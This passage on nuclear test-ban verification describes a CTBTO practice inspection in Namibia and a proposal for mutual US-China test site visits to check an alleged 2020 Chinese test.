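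An on-site inspection would be the most direct way to check whether a country had carried out a nuclear test. In November 2026, Robert Floyd, who heads the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, described a practice inspection in Namibia to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part. One group planted evidence of a test, without using nuclear material, and an inspection team had to find it while other participants played the state under suspicion. Floyd can't send a real team until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 specific countries. It still lacks nine of them, including China, Russia and the United States.

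Rodgers and Bermudez recommend that the United States and China visit each other's test sites. Such visits could provide some evidence sooner, if inspectors could choose which tunnels to enter. Some products of a nuclear explosion stay radioactive for decades, so a sample from the right tunnel could still confirm the alleged 2020 test. If China chose the tunnel, finding nothing there would be weak evidence that no test took place. An assessor should review the accusation when the next US compliance report appears, or earlier if the two countries agree on visits or the United States releases more data.
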